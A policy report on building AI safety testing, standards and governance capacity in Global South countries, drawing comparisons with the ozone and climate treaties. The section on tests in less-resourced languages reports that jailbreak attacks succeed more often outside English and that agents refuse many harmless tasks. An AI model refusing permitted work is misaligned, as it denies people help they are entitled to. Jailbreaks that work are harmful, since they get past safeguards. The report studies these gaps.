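A centre at the Indian university IIT Madras and the Brazilian institute ITS Rio helped found the Global South AI Safety Research Network in New Delhi in February 2026. Speakers at the launch called it the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI. The founders planned five projects for the first year, on multilingual benchmarks, harms related to gender, government purchasing, evaluation methods and health information systems. Urvashi Aneja of Digital Futures Lab, another founder, argued that many countries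 are unlikely to have their own institutes soon, so civil society should help fill the gap. Civil society groups can publish findings, but they can't force a developer to open a model or a ministry to stop using one.

Researchers have also proposed an institute for the whole of Africa. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) proposes it alongside tests in more than 25 African languages, an early warning system and an annual safety forum at the African Union. The paper reports that only 26.8% of the African states examined had done anything concrete on AI safety, accuracy or reliability, and that no African country hosted a dedicated AI safety institute. The network's reports, however, credit one in Kenya. Stephanie Kasaon co-wrote the paper and was one of Kenya's contributors to the joint tests, so the authors presumably knew about the Kenyan body and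 didn't consider it a dedicated institute.

### What tests in less-resourced languages have found

Developers and researchers test the safety of frontier models almost entirely in English, according to *LSR* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for West African languages. The network's joint tests and several recent studies have begun to cover languages with less digital text. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, by Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), reports the joint test of AI agents, which can use tools such as email. *AfriGuard*, by Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026), covers ten African languages. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) compares English with Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin.

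| Test | Models | Languages | Size | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vij and colleagues (run by February 2025) | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | 10, including Swahili, Farsi and Telugu | Up to 699 prompts per language | On average, 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable |
| Seah and colleagues (July 2025) | Two unnamed models, one of them open-weight | 9, including Swahili, Hindi and Telugu | 156 tasks per language | On average, the agents passed about 46% and 23% of tasks |
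| Azime and colleagues (October 2026) | Safety filters and general models, open and closed | 10 African languages and English | 982 to 1,000 test prompts per African language | Nearly half of the safety filters scored 53.1% or less at telling safe prompts from unsafe ones |
| *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (October 2026) | Six models | English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin | 400 prompts per language | Most models refused less often, and attacks succeeded more often, outside English |

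In Vij and colleagues' tests, safety in other languages was within about 10–15% of the English level. Both models did worst on jailbreaking prompts, which try to trick a model into ignoring its rules. In Japanese, Korean and Swahili, at least one model gave acceptable answers to only about half of these prompts. Japan and South Korea are rich, and their languages have plenty of digital text, so this weakness isn't confined to poor countries. In Swahili, the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points in some categories, so a ministry might gain more from choosing the better model than from waiting for either to improve.

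The results for agents look alarming but are harder to interpret, because an agent could fail a task by refusing a harmless request or using a tool badly, as well as by doing something harmful. In English, agents failed to carry out roughly 30% of the harmless tasks. Seah and colleagues found no consistent advantage for English, since only one of the two models did better in it. Their AI graders disagreed with people on 15% to 41% of tasks and were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili. In the earlier chatbot test, Swahili wasn't among the six languages where disagreement exceeded 5%, so a grader that works well on conversations may still judge agents poorly.

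Azime and colleagues used equal numbers of safe and unsafe prompts, so a filter that blocked everything would score badly. The scores count both missed dangers and false alarms, and guessing would score about 50%, so the weakest filters were barely useful. Another AI model, Grok 3, wrote the prompts, and native speakers checked them. Real users may phrase things less predictably. The researchers also trained small filters for African languages that performed about as well as models up to 30 times larger. A country without much compute could run filters like these.

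Azime and colleagues also found that general models often answered unsafe requests instead of refusing them, but wrote too poorly in the language for the answers to help. The Yoruba results suggest the same. As models get better at African languages, this accidental protection could disappear unless developers also teach the models to refuse in those languages.

The exact percentages from the joint tests are out of date. Mistral Large and Gemma 2 came out in 2024, and few developers would choose them for a new product now. The gibberish and mixed languages that Kenya's institute saw in Swahili answers are probably much rarer, and agents no longer fail so often at simple tasks. The general finding that safety is weaker in African languages has held up better, because Azime and colleagues found similar gaps in 2026 with newer open-weight and closed models. But the network hasn't published results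 from rerunning its prompts on current models, so it's unclear how much the gap has narrowed.

### Testing a Swahili health chatbot

Suppose Kenya's health ministry wants to offer patients a chatbot in Swahili. Its main worry is that the chatbot will tell someone with an emergency to stay at home. The ministry appoints a doctor to lead the test and an engineer to run it.

The team decides on 1,000 prompts, about the size of Azime and colleagues' Swahili test set. Nurses write 500 prompts that describe emergencies in patients' words and 300 ordinary questions that the chatbot should answer without alarm. The team borrows the other 200, a mix of safe and unsafe requests, from Azime and colleagues. Three nurses who speak Swahili grade every answer. The times, pay and prices in the table are assumptions.

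| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Project lead and engineer | Three months each, at $3,000 a month | $18,000 |
| Writing 800 prompts | 15 minutes each, at $15 an hour | $3,000 |
| Grading 1,000 answers | Three graders, 4 minutes per answer, at $15 an hour | $3,000 |
| Using the chatbot | 1.5 million tokens (word fragments), at $20 per million | $30 |
| Total | | $24,030 |

Three-quarters of the money spent on the test pays for two people, and almost none pays for compute. If salaries and fees doubled, the test would cost less than $50,000. An average institute's annual budget of $10 million would pay for about 400 tests at the original price.

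The ministry could spend even less at first by trying 50 emergency prompts in a week, as the French institute's advice suggests. If the chatbot gave dangerous answers to five of them, the ministry would know the chatbot wasn't ready without trying the other 950.

The full test is better at catching a bad chatbot than at proving a good one safe. If the chatbot gave dangerous advice on 25 of the 500 emergencies, its true failure rate on similar questions would probably be between 3% and 7%. If it gave no dangerous advice, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6%. At that rate, 100,000 emergency questions a year would lead to about 600 dangerous answers. The ministry would therefore need a way for patients and clinics to report mistakes after the launch.

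It would also need to repeat the test whenever the developer changed the model. With the prompts already written, each repeat might take the two staff members a month and cost about $9,000. Four repeats a year would cost $36,000, 1.5 times the cost of the first test. A one-off grant would therefore be a poor way to pay for this testing. All 12 African projects that Adan and colleagues studied relied on time-limited resources.

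### National, regional, shared or borrowed testing

A national institute gives a government the most control, because the government can choose which risks to test for and repeat the tests. India and Brazil could afford an institute of average size. For Barbados or Malawi, spending $10 million a year on one would be hard to justify, but a few people inside a ministry could run tests like the one above.

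A regional institute would suit languages spoken in several countries. Swahili is an official language in Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda, so one team of graders could serve all three. Ten governments sharing an institute of average size would each pay $1 million a year, and a developer would find it harder to ignore ten customers than one. But the governments would have to agree on which languages and risks to prioritize, and each would still have to act on the results at home.

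Shared tests cost a country less and give its staff experience, and the test repository promised in the Paris Call could make them cheaper still. Adan and colleagues warn that taking part doesn't bring control. Of the 12 African projects, only two had a high degree of independence, and both controlled their own resources and the design of their tests. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions partly build in this link, but they propose practical remedies. They want each participant in a joint test to lead one part of it, use the model directly and keep the right to reuse the tests. The lead institutes could easily grant most of this.

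Joint testing might also increase buy-in. Kenya, the network's only lower-middle-income member, signed the Call for Control at its launch, while India and Brazil, which aren't members, did not. Three countries are far too few to show that joint testing led Kenya to sign, and a government that already cared about safety would be more likely to both join the network and sign.

Relying on other countries' results is cheapest, and for the most dangerous capabilities there is often no alternative. But governments that do so have to trust a lot that they can't check. Canada's institute recommends that evaluators be as open as possible but withhold sensitive material, such as test data on biological weapons or cyberattacks. Withholding it is sensible, but a government in Accra might then see the conclusion without the evidence. Tests in English also reveal little about how a model behaves in Hausa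 or Yoruba.

The most practical choice for many countries is probably to run their own tests on the systems they buy, share language tests with their neighbours, and rely on the larger institutes to test for weapons and loss-of-control risks.

### Do the institutes test the wrong systems?

Galdon Clavell and Magaard say that AI safety institutes also neglect present-day harms by ignoring systems already in use. Researchers have documented 234 algorithms in Latin America's public sector alone. Galdon Clavell and Magaard found fewer than 20 published independent audits and assessments of deployed systems over ten years across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, and South and Southeast Asia. The North has the same kind of institutes, but it also has other forms of scrutiny. Britain, for example, had 524 firms selling AI assurance in 2024.

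Their strongest example is an algorithm that a Latin American government used to score 3.9 million children and identify those at risk. The system had a headline accuracy score of 0.94 out of 1, but it missed about one in four of the children who entered programmes that separated them from their families. It also scored 16- and 17-year-olds, although its developers had left them out of the training data. The auditors delivered their report in March 2020, but nobody has published it. In Brazil, they examined 2,874 records from a hospital that used a system to predict which patients would deteriorate. Among patients aged 18 to 39, its alarms were correct for 67.9% of the men it flagged but only 39.3% of the women. Testing a frontier model would not have revealed the problems in either system.

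Galdon Clavell and Magaard write for Eticas, an organisation that carries out such audits and would benefit from more demand for them. They also overstate how narrow the network's work is, treating the International AI Safety Report as the network's first report when it is a separate project. The network's joint tests are better evidence of what it does, and they covered fraud, privacy and money laundering. Singapore's institute has also published advice on testing whole AI systems as well as the models inside them. Still, the joint tests used simulated tools and standard prompts, and none examined a system that a government was using on its own citizens.

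Defenders of the institutes can reply that the few countries able to run frontier tests should concentrate on them. If Britain's institute spent its time on Kenyan health chatbots, few others could take over its work on biological weapons risks, whereas Kenya could hire nurses and an engineer to test the chatbots itself. This is a good reason for the British institute to keep its priorities and for a new African institute not to copy them.

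Galdon Clavell and Magaard think the main thing missing is someone to require audits and pay for them, and that testing capacity would follow. They want the development banks and foundations that finance many public AI systems to make independent testing a condition of their money. The low cost of the Swahili example supports their view, as do their 13 lighter assessments in Africa and the Asia-Pacific region, which found fixable problems in every system. But money isn't always enough. Amnesty International couldn't complete its audit of a welfare algorithm in the Indian state of Telangana because it was denied access to the system.

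## Who writes AI safety standards, and who can adopt them?

Experts from rich countries and China lead most of the work on international AI standards, although more developing countries now have a vote. Any government can adopt a finished standard, but far fewer can check whether companies follow it or penalise those that don't.

### From proposal to binding rule

A technical standard is an agreed way of doing something, such as describing a risk or running a test. Companies can ignore it unless a law or contract requires it. The main committee for AI standards is SC 42, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) run jointly. Its members are national standards bodies.

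SC 42's best-known standard is probably ISO/IEC 42001, for organisations that develop or use AI. An organisation that follows it adopts an AI policy, assigns clear responsibilities, assesses risks and audits itself regularly. According to the *Strategic Business Plan* (2025) of ISO/IEC JTC 1, SC 42's parent committee, the standard follows the approach of ISO/IEC 27001, the widely used information security standard. It sets no threshold that a product must pass, so a company could have thorough documentation under 42001 and still release a chatbot that gives dangerous advice in Swahili.

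The standard took about four years to develop. SC 42 set up an advisory group on the idea in October 2019, approved a study justifying the project in April 2020, and approved the project itself in October 2020 (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024). A working group then drafted the text, national bodies commented and voted on it, and ISO and IEC published it in December 2023. Amendments can be slow too; SC 42 allowed 36 months for a change to its terminology standard (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, 2024). Developers release several generations of models in that time, so the process suits terms and procedures better than limits on particular capabilities.

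Each country has one vote in ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, according to slides by Diab, the committee's American chair. *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) lists 34 resolutions, which members passed unanimously unless otherwise stated. Much of the argument happens before the vote, among the people who draft the text and answer comments, so a country that only votes probably has little influence.

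A government can give a finished standard force by buying only from suppliers that follow it. World Trade Organization rules also require governments to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards, although developing countries aren't expected to use standards that don't suit their needs.

The third way is through law. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a company following certain European standards meets the matching legal requirements, which is called a "presumption of conformity". According to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), the committee writing those standards has more than 300 experts from over 20 countries and is also comparing ISO and IEC texts with the Act's clauses. Following ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't by itself give a company the presumption, but wording from SC 42 could still enter European standards and then affect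 an exporter in Nairobi.

### Who does the writing?

SC 42 has grown quickly. In December 2020 it had 31 participating members, which vote and send experts, and 16 observers, according to an archived ISO page. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025) lists 49 participating members and 26 observers as of September 2025, with more than a third of the national bodies coming from developing countries. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *JTC 1/SC 42 Business Plan* (2024) gave the same share a year earlier, so developing countries seem to be joining at about the same rate as rich ones.

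Neither plan breaks the members down by income. A public list from about 2024 names 41 participating members. Under the World Bank's 2025 classification, 28 are high-income countries, six upper-middle-income, four lower-middle-income and three low-income (the Democratic Republic of Congo, Rwanda and Uganda).

Leadership is more concentrated than membership. In November 2024, 11 of the 13 people leading SC 42's working groups came from rich countries. The others came from China and South Africa, and the South African represented a partner committee on language. China has more influence in the wider system than its one post suggests. The United States Studies Centre, an Australian research group, finds that China is now the most active participant across ISO and IEC, while American engagement has levelled off or declined. China's example suggests that a country can gain influence through decades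 of steady investment, though few developing countries could invest on that scale.

Attendance also varies. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2025) lists 29 participating members at the parent committee's meeting in Singapore in May 2025, ten of them low- or middle-income countries. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026) lists 25 at a meeting in São Paulo a year later, five of them low- or middle-income. No low-income country attended either meeting as a participating member. Ecuador went to Singapore but not to São Paulo, which is much closer, so distance can't fully explain who attends.

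Even a country with registered experts may contribute little. In the Bureau of Indian Standards' *List of Experts registered in sub-groups of JTC 1/SC 42*, which begins with the group responsible for ISO/IEC 42001, two of the first four experts had offered to help with another standard and then stopped replying. India can contribute when it has the right person. For example, an Indian expert edited an SC 42 standard on managing big-data projects.

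The direct cost of taking part is modest. If a standards body pays an expert $3,000 a month, as in the Swahili chatbot example, and SC 42 takes up one day a week, the expert's time costs $7,200 a year. Two trips a year to plenary meetings at $3,000 each would bring the total to $13,200 a year, or about $40,000 over the three years it took to write 42001. About half of plenary attendees join online, which would save the travel money but can mean working through the night.

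Finding the expert and deciding which projects deserve the time is probably harder. ISO developed 1,126 standards in 2024, or about three a day, according to the World Bank (2025). A standards body with a small staff may reasonably put food or electrical safety ahead of AI.

Singapore shows how much a small country can do if it has money and staff. IMDA and EnterpriseSG's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) describes Singapore's proposal for the first international standard on testing generative AI, covering benchmarks and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail). SC 42 discussed the proposal in Singapore in April 2026, at its first plenary in Southeast Asia. Singapore also helped train officials from neighbouring countries.

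ANSI's *Broad-Based Foundational Training Workshop on International AI Standardization* (2026) gives the agenda for a three-day course in Singapore. ANSI, the American standards body, runs SC 42's secretariat, and the speakers included American diplomats. Such courses can help newcomers, but they also let a powerful country promote a standards system in which it already has influence. China could do the same through WAICO.

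### From adoption to enforcement

Formally adopting AI standards may require very little. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) scores countries partly on whether they have published AI standards, and identical copies of international ones count, so a ministry could meet that criterion by reissuing an ISO text. The criteria also cover membership of SC 42 and arrangements for checking compliance, but not enforcement.

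The table compares three regions or countries at each stage. ASEAN is the association of Southeast Asian countries. The entries on African and Brazilian bills describe their status in mid-2025, when Okolo and Raji reviewed them.

| Stage | ASEAN | Africa | Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | Singapore proposed a standard on testing generative AI | Nigeria and South Africa attended the parent committee's meetings in May 2025 and May 2026 | Hosted the parent committee in May 2026 |
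| Formal adoption | Voluntary regional guide since February 2024; Singapore has a national adoption programme for 42001 | Non-binding African Union strategy since July 2024; bills pending in Kenya and Nigeria | Senate passed an AI bill in December 2024, but it was not yet law |
| Checking compliance | The guide includes risk-assessment templates; Singapore accredits certifiers for 42001 | Nigeria's main bill requires risk assessments but lacks technical specifications | The bill requires risk assessment before a system reaches the market |
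| Enforcement | None under the guide | Nigeria's main bill includes penalties; critics say Kenya's lacks effective enforcement | The bill includes penalties and a national regulatory system |

Singapore is the only country in the table with a working programme for checking compliance with ISO/IEC 42001, and it is much richer than the others. Brazil has the most complete plan on paper. If its bill becomes law, its regulators will still need enough staff to examine the assessments they receive.

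The text of 42001 costs roughly 200 Swiss francs, though a company may need several related standards as well. Certification costs far more. An outside auditor visits the company, and a certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter check each year. Certifiers set their own prices, but we can roughly estimate the cost for a startup in Nairobi with 40 employees. If the first audit takes eight days, two later checks take three days each, and an auditor charges $1,000 a day, three years of certification cost $14,000, enough to pay a local engineer for nearly five months. Three flights for a foreign auditor might add $4,500, and the company's staff would also need time to prepare.

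The certificate would cover only the startup's management system. Certifying the product would require separate tests.

Certifiers need checking as well, or they could sell certificates to anyone. In 2025, SC 42 published ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for bodies that audit and certify AI management systems. An accreditation body can use it to decide which certifiers to accredit. Countries without an accreditation body can share one. SADCAS already accredits laboratories and certifiers for several southern African countries, and a shared body like it could also accredit AI certifiers. Governments could do this long before each could afford its own accreditation body.

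### How far do European rules reach?

The EU's AI Act applies to companies outside Europe that sell AI systems there, and to some whose systems produce results that people in the EU use. The Act treats hiring as a high-risk use, so a Kenyan company that sells a Dutch employer software for sorting job applications must meet European requirements. The company might then follow them for all its customers because one version is cheaper to maintain. Kenyan lawmakers might also copy the rules.

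It's too early to judge how much the EU's rules will change the products companies offer outside the EU, because its requirements for high-risk systems are still being phased in. European rules may spread less through software than through physical goods, since a developer can switch off a feature only for European users.

Okolo and Raji describe Latin American bills that sort AI systems by risk, much as the EU does. Chile's bill has four levels, from unacceptable risk to no risk, and also covers systems from abroad. Mexico's has three levels and requires approval before deployment. Vietnam and Kazakhstan passed AI laws in late 2025 that also sort systems by risk.

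Other frameworks resemble the EU's AI Act less closely. ASEAN's guide has three levels of risk but no banned category, while Nigeria's main bill has no risk levels. The African Union's strategy shares some wording with the AI Act but groups risks differently. Resemblance doesn't prove that anyone copied Europe, because regulators sorted medicines and machinery by risk long before the AI Act.

About 38 of the African Union's 55 members have data protection laws that cover automated processing, and many governments have used Europe's data law as a model. Far fewer have passed a law on AI. So far, the EU seems to have influenced how lawmakers describe AI risks more than what companies outside Europe do.

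### What happened with food and factory standards?

Older trade research shows that demanding standards can look very costly to poor exporters, and that cost forecasts can be wrong. In 2001, the economists Tsunehiro Otsuki, John Wilson and Mirvat Sewadeh studied planned EU limits on aflatoxin, a poison from mould that grows on nuts and grain. Using trade data for nine African and 15 European countries, they estimated that the limits would cut African exports of cereals, dried fruit and nuts to Europe by 64%, or $670 million, compared with an international standard. The stricter limits would prevent about 1.4 deaths a year per billion people.

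Bo Xiong and John Beghin later found that the EU's tighter limits in 2002 had no significant effect on African groundnut exports. Domestic production problems seemed to hold exporters back more than access to Europe did. The earlier forecast also covered other products, so the two studies don't completely contradict each other. But the later result is a reason not to blame foreign standards for everything a country fails to sell. A Kenyan AI company that loses a European contract may already have lacked customers, data or money before it needed a certificate.

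Neither aflatoxin study tested whether technical help works. A randomised experiment on management in large Indian textile firms, by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, is a better guide. Some factories received months of free consulting on practices such as quality control and inventory. Adopting these practices raised their productivity by 17% in the first year. About eight years later, the factories had dropped around half of the practices but were still well ahead of the comparison group.

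The practices taught in the textile factory experiment are more like the routines in ISO/IEC 42001 than a test of a model, so the experiment is reasonably encouraging evidence that companies can be taught to follow a management standard. But better quality control makes a textile factory money, while a company that assesses AI risks may mostly protect other people. It would then have less reason to continue the assessments once the consultants left. The factories also received far more help than officials get from a three-day workshop.

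It is harder to show that help raises participation in writing standards. The Codex Trust Fund, which two UN agencies set up in 2003, has paid for delegates from poorer countries to attend meetings on food standards. Because the fund pays for attendance, higher attendance is weak evidence of influence. Better measures would be how often changes proposed by these delegates reach the final text, and whether the delegates keep attending after the funding ends. SC 42 could record both for the countries that took part in the Singapore training.

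### A common minimum

At the UN's Global Dialogue in Geneva in July 2026, Costa Rica suggested reaching "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) says countries could achieve this with shared terms, comparable risk classes, consistent documentation, compatible incident reports and ways to evaluate AI in several languages. Each country would keep its own laws, but a Costa Rican regulator could understand a report from Ghana without first working out what the Ghanaian regulator meant by "serious incident".

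Companies could also reuse the same evidence in several markets. If the Nairobi startup needed a separate $14,000 audit in each of five countries, it would pay $70,000 over three years, $56,000 more than if all five accepted one audit. Digital Watch's *Smart Regulation Rightsizing Governance for the AI Revolution* (2026) reports that a policy lead at the Canadian developer Cohere similarly warned in New Delhi that separate rules in each country could price out startups. Cohere would benefit from fewer rules, but a small African company would probably save a larger share of its income.

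Agreeing on common terms is closer to a coordination problem than agreeing on limits to training, so it should be easier. Chatham House accepts that the UN process can't bind the United States or China and expects it to help mainly among other countries.

Critics object that rules borrowed from elsewhere can become laws that no one can enforce. Okolo and Raji describe this worry about European rules, which assume institutions and social norms that many countries don't share. Schoemaker (2026), in *UN's Global Digital Compact Review Could Sideline the Global South*, argues that standards "encode the assumptions of whoever writes them", while others pay to adapt. Suppose a country copies a rule requiring an independent assessment of every AI system used in hospitals but has no qualified assessors. It would have to keep out useful systems or approve them without a real check, and companies would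 soon learn to ignore the law.

This objection is strong against copying another country's duties but weaker against sharing vocabulary. Two countries can both call a hospital chatbot "high risk" while one requires an independent audit and the other requires only a trial and a complaints phone number. But risk classes aren't neutral. A chatbot that is fairly safe in Finland, where a patient can easily see a doctor, may be much more dangerous in a district with no doctor. "Comparable" classes should therefore let countries explain why they rate the same system differently.

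A country's duties could grow with its capacity. Cai and Guan (2026), in *The Differentiated Global South*, a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, recommend phased rules for countries with little capacity, and want governments to recognise one another's testing tools. It would be hard to use a ranking to decide which countries qualify for a slower schedule. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) combines measures of economic weight, infrastructure, diplomacy and governance into scores from 3.42 for Kenya to 8.15 for France. Neighbouring scores are at most 0.55 apart, so there is no obvious cutoff.

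Governments could tie each duty to the capacity it needs. A duty to report incidents could begin when a country has an office to receive the reports, and compulsory audits when it has access to accredited auditors. To stop governments from delaying forever, other countries could review their progress, as Schoemaker suggests for digital governance more broadly. In the meantime, a health ministry could put the common terms into its contracts for AI systems and withhold payment from a supplier that doesn't report failures.

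## What do the climate and ozone agreements show?

Governments have written common rules for very unequal countries before, most successfully in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer. It gave developing countries extra time and money and restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Almost every country joined, and they have phased out nearly all the chemicals that destroy ozone. The climate agreements have done worse. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set no emission targets for developing countries, and the United States never ratified it. The Paris Agreement of 2015 lets each country choose its own target. Nearly every country joined, but their targets are too weak to meet the agreement's goal. An agreement can therefore succeed despite inequality between countries, but the ozone treaty had advantages that an AI treaty would mostly lack.

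### Common but differentiated responsibilities

Governments adopted the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities" at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, and some civil society groups now want to apply it to AI. Under this principle, rich countries should do more because they caused most of the environmental damage and have more money and technology. These two reasons don't always apply to the same countries. In AI, for example, Norway could afford to pay a lot but has no frontier developer whose risks it would be responsible for.

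The Montreal Protocol predates the phrase "common but differentiated responsibilities", but it applied the same idea by giving developing countries more time to comply. The Kyoto Protocol exempted them from binding emissions targets, and the Paris Agreement lets every country set its own target according to its circumstances.

| | Montreal Protocol (1987) | Kyoto Protocol (1997) | Paris Agreement (2015) |
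|---|---|---|---|
| Duties of rich countries | Binding cuts, later full phase-outs | Binding emission targets | Targets they set themselves, plus finance for others |
| Duties of developing countries | Binding cuts after a delay, initially ten years | No emission targets | Targets they set themselves, often partly conditional on finance |
| Money | A fund pays agreed extra costs | Rich countries can buy credits from projects in developing countries | A collective goal of $100 billion a year, rising to $300 billion by 2035 |
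| Trade limits with non-members | Yes | No | No |
| United States | Member | Signed, never ratified | Joined and left twice |

### How the Montreal Protocol brought in developing countries

The Montreal Protocol mainly targeted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans. It first required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1999. A developing country that used less than 0.3 kg of the controlled chemicals per person each year could delay its cuts by ten years and increase its use in the meantime.

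The delay by itself persuaded few of them to join. *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* (DeSombre, 2000) reports that when negotiations on a fund began, Mexico, Nigeria and Venezuela were the only major CFC users in the developing world that had joined. This was a serious gap because forecasters expected India and China alone to account for a third of the world's CFC use by 2008.

The trade limits put pressure on countries that imported CFCs. Members could trade the controlled chemicals only with other members, so an importer that stayed out risked losing its supply. But China and India made their own CFCs and could have supplied other countries outside the treaty.

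In 1990, governments agreed to set up the Multilateral Fund, which pays the agreed extra cost of giving up ozone-depleting chemicals. If converting a refrigerator factory in Lagos costs $500,000 and saves the owner $100,000 on materials, the extra cost is $400,000. The Fund would not pay for anything the factory was going to buy anyway. Developed and developing countries have equal numbers of seats on the committee that approves projects, and a vote needs a majority of both groups. China joined the Montreal Protocol soon after governments had agreed on the Fund, and India joined in 1992. The protocol had 24 signatories in 1987 and 170 members by September 1999. The Environmental Protection Network's *Stratospheric Ozone Multilateral Fund Fact Sheet* (2019) puts the number of members at 197.

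The Multilateral Fund has been fairly cheap. By May 1997, it had allocated about $570 million, 26% of it to China, according to *International Environment*, a report by the US Congress's audit office. The Fund now reports $4.3 billion in grants for 10,198 projects in 144 developing countries, or roughly $120 million a year since 1991. Its *Pioneering environmental change* says that 510,094 tonnes of ozone-depleting production and consumption have been phased out in that time, with each chemical weighted by how much ozone it destroys. That is about $8,400 a tonne. The true figure is probably somewhat lower, because part of the money went to cutting other gases.

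The design also rewarded some bad behaviour. Developing countries could expand production during the delay and later ask the Fund to pay for closing the plants. In 1996, China applied for money to convert one plant that made halons, which are fire-fighting chemicals, while it was building others. The Fund's committee stopped paying for such cases. In 1999, Malaysia said it would have to delay its phase-out of CFCs until more money was available. DeSombre was unsure whether the large developing countries would ever stop using the chemicals. *Who will win the ozone game?* argues that the ten-year delay made the whole agreement unstable.

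These worries were reasonable but proved too pessimistic. According to the Multilateral Fund, developing countries have completely phased out CFCs and halons. The Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty, says the world has phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances.

Members have since extended the protocol to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs but are powerful greenhouse gases. World production and use of HFCs peaked in 2023, and almost all members have met their first targets, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026). Funding is now tighter. An expert panel estimated that the Fund would need $1.23–1.69 billion for 2027–2029, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). In November 2026, governments agreed on $695 million, 41–57% of the estimate. Nearly half of the $695 million was carried over from earlier years, so slow spending may be as much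 of a problem as reluctant donors.

### Why Kyoto lost the United States

In July 1997, five months before governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 for the Byrd–Hagel resolution. It opposed any climate treaty that limited rich countries' emissions without also limiting those of developing countries over the same period. President Bill Clinton's administration signed the protocol in 1998 but never asked the Senate to ratify it, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001.

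The Kyoto Protocol's exemption for developing countries clearly reduced support for the treaty in Washington, which matters for any AI agreement that would bind American companies but not Chinese ones. It's less clear that the exemption was decisive, because the Senate's 1997 resolution also opposed any treaty that would seriously harm the American economy. The Paris Agreement suggests that this economic objection would have remained even without the exemption. It asks every country for a pledge, including China and India, and the United States has still left it twice.

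The United States also needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate to ratify a treaty. *The Participation Dilemma* (Bellelli, Aftab and Scarpa, 2022), a survey of statistical research on environmental treaties, reports that countries were less likely to ratify Kyoto when more people or institutions at home could block it.

The exemption may also have moved some pollution instead of preventing it. Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr estimated that countries with Kyoto targets came to import goods containing 8% more carbon, and that their exports fell by about 10%. Bellelli and colleagues suspect the fall in exports is overstated, because Chinese exports grew fivefold between 2001 and 2007 for other reasons. An AI agreement that bound only some countries could have a similar problem if developers moved their training to countries outside it.

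### What Paris asks for, and what happened in Antalya

Under the Paris Agreement, a country must submit a target and report on its progress, but it has no legal duty to meet the target. Many developing countries submit two targets, one they will pursue alone and a more ambitious one that depends on foreign money or technology. This lets a country such as Kenya promise more than it could pay for alone, without being blamed if the money never comes.

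By 18 November 2026, 167 members of the Paris Agreement had submitted new targets, according to the UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft from the latest UN climate conference. The draft gives expected warming of about 2.6°C if countries fully carry out their current plans, compared with more than 4°C in some projections from before the agreement. The agreement isn't responsible for the whole difference, since solar panels and batteries also became much cheaper. Warming of 2.6°C would still miss the agreement's goal of staying well below 2°C by a wide margin.

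Members have been slower to report progress than to set targets. By November 2026, almost two years after the deadline, they had submitted 140 first progress reports, and more than 50 members had not reported. The poorest countries and small islands are allowed to report when they are able to, so we can't tell from the total how many governments were unwilling to report and how many lacked the staff.

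COP31 in Antalya, the conference that produced the draft, ended on 22 November without an overall agreement. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the European Union, Britain and several countries vulnerable to climate change rejected the proposed pact, which lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels or increasing climate finance. Many developing countries complained about the lack of progress on finance, including on a proposed $120 billion target for helping countries adapt. Governments did agree on 36 narrower items, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*.

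Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the European Union for the failure. They write for Third World Network, which campaigns for developing countries, and say many of those countries would have accepted the pact despite its weakness on finance. Both accounts suggest that the final split wasn't simply between rich and poor countries. Some poor countries wanted a stronger text because they are so exposed to climate change, much as Barbados does on AI.

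### Late and shrinking climate finance

In 2009, rich countries promised to provide and raise $100 billion a year for developing countries by 2020. They met the goal two years late. The OECD counted $89.6 billion in 2021 and $115.9 billion in 2022. In 2024, governments agreed on a new goal of at least $300 billion a year by 2035.

Even the old annual goal for climate finance was about 23 times the total that the ozone treaty's Multilateral Fund has granted in 35 years. Climate finance is also harder to count, because it includes loans and private investment, while the Fund mostly pays for specific projects with agreed costs.

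*Climate-finance pledges fall 70% as countries meet at COP31* (Gabbatiss, 2026) reports that rich countries have promised about $12 billion a year in public climate finance for the next few years, down from around $40 billion. Most earlier pledges ran out in 2025, the United States has withdrawn from international climate efforts, and only five countries have announced new multi-year pledges, with Britain the only major donor among them. Actual spending may fall less than the pledges, since Germany, France and Japan could still spend money they haven't pledged. But a developing country that made its target conditional on climate finance has good reason to doubt that the money will arrive, and the theory of side payments predicts that it will then want a larger promise or payment up front.

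### Did money or trade limits bring countries into the Montreal Protocol?

Poorer countries ratify fewer environmental treaties. Bellelli and colleagues report that high-income countries have ratified 57.4% of the treaties open to them, compared with 42.9% for developing countries as a whole and 35.7% for the least developed. This could mean that poor governments care less about the environment, or that they have fewer lawyers and diplomats to work through the treaties.

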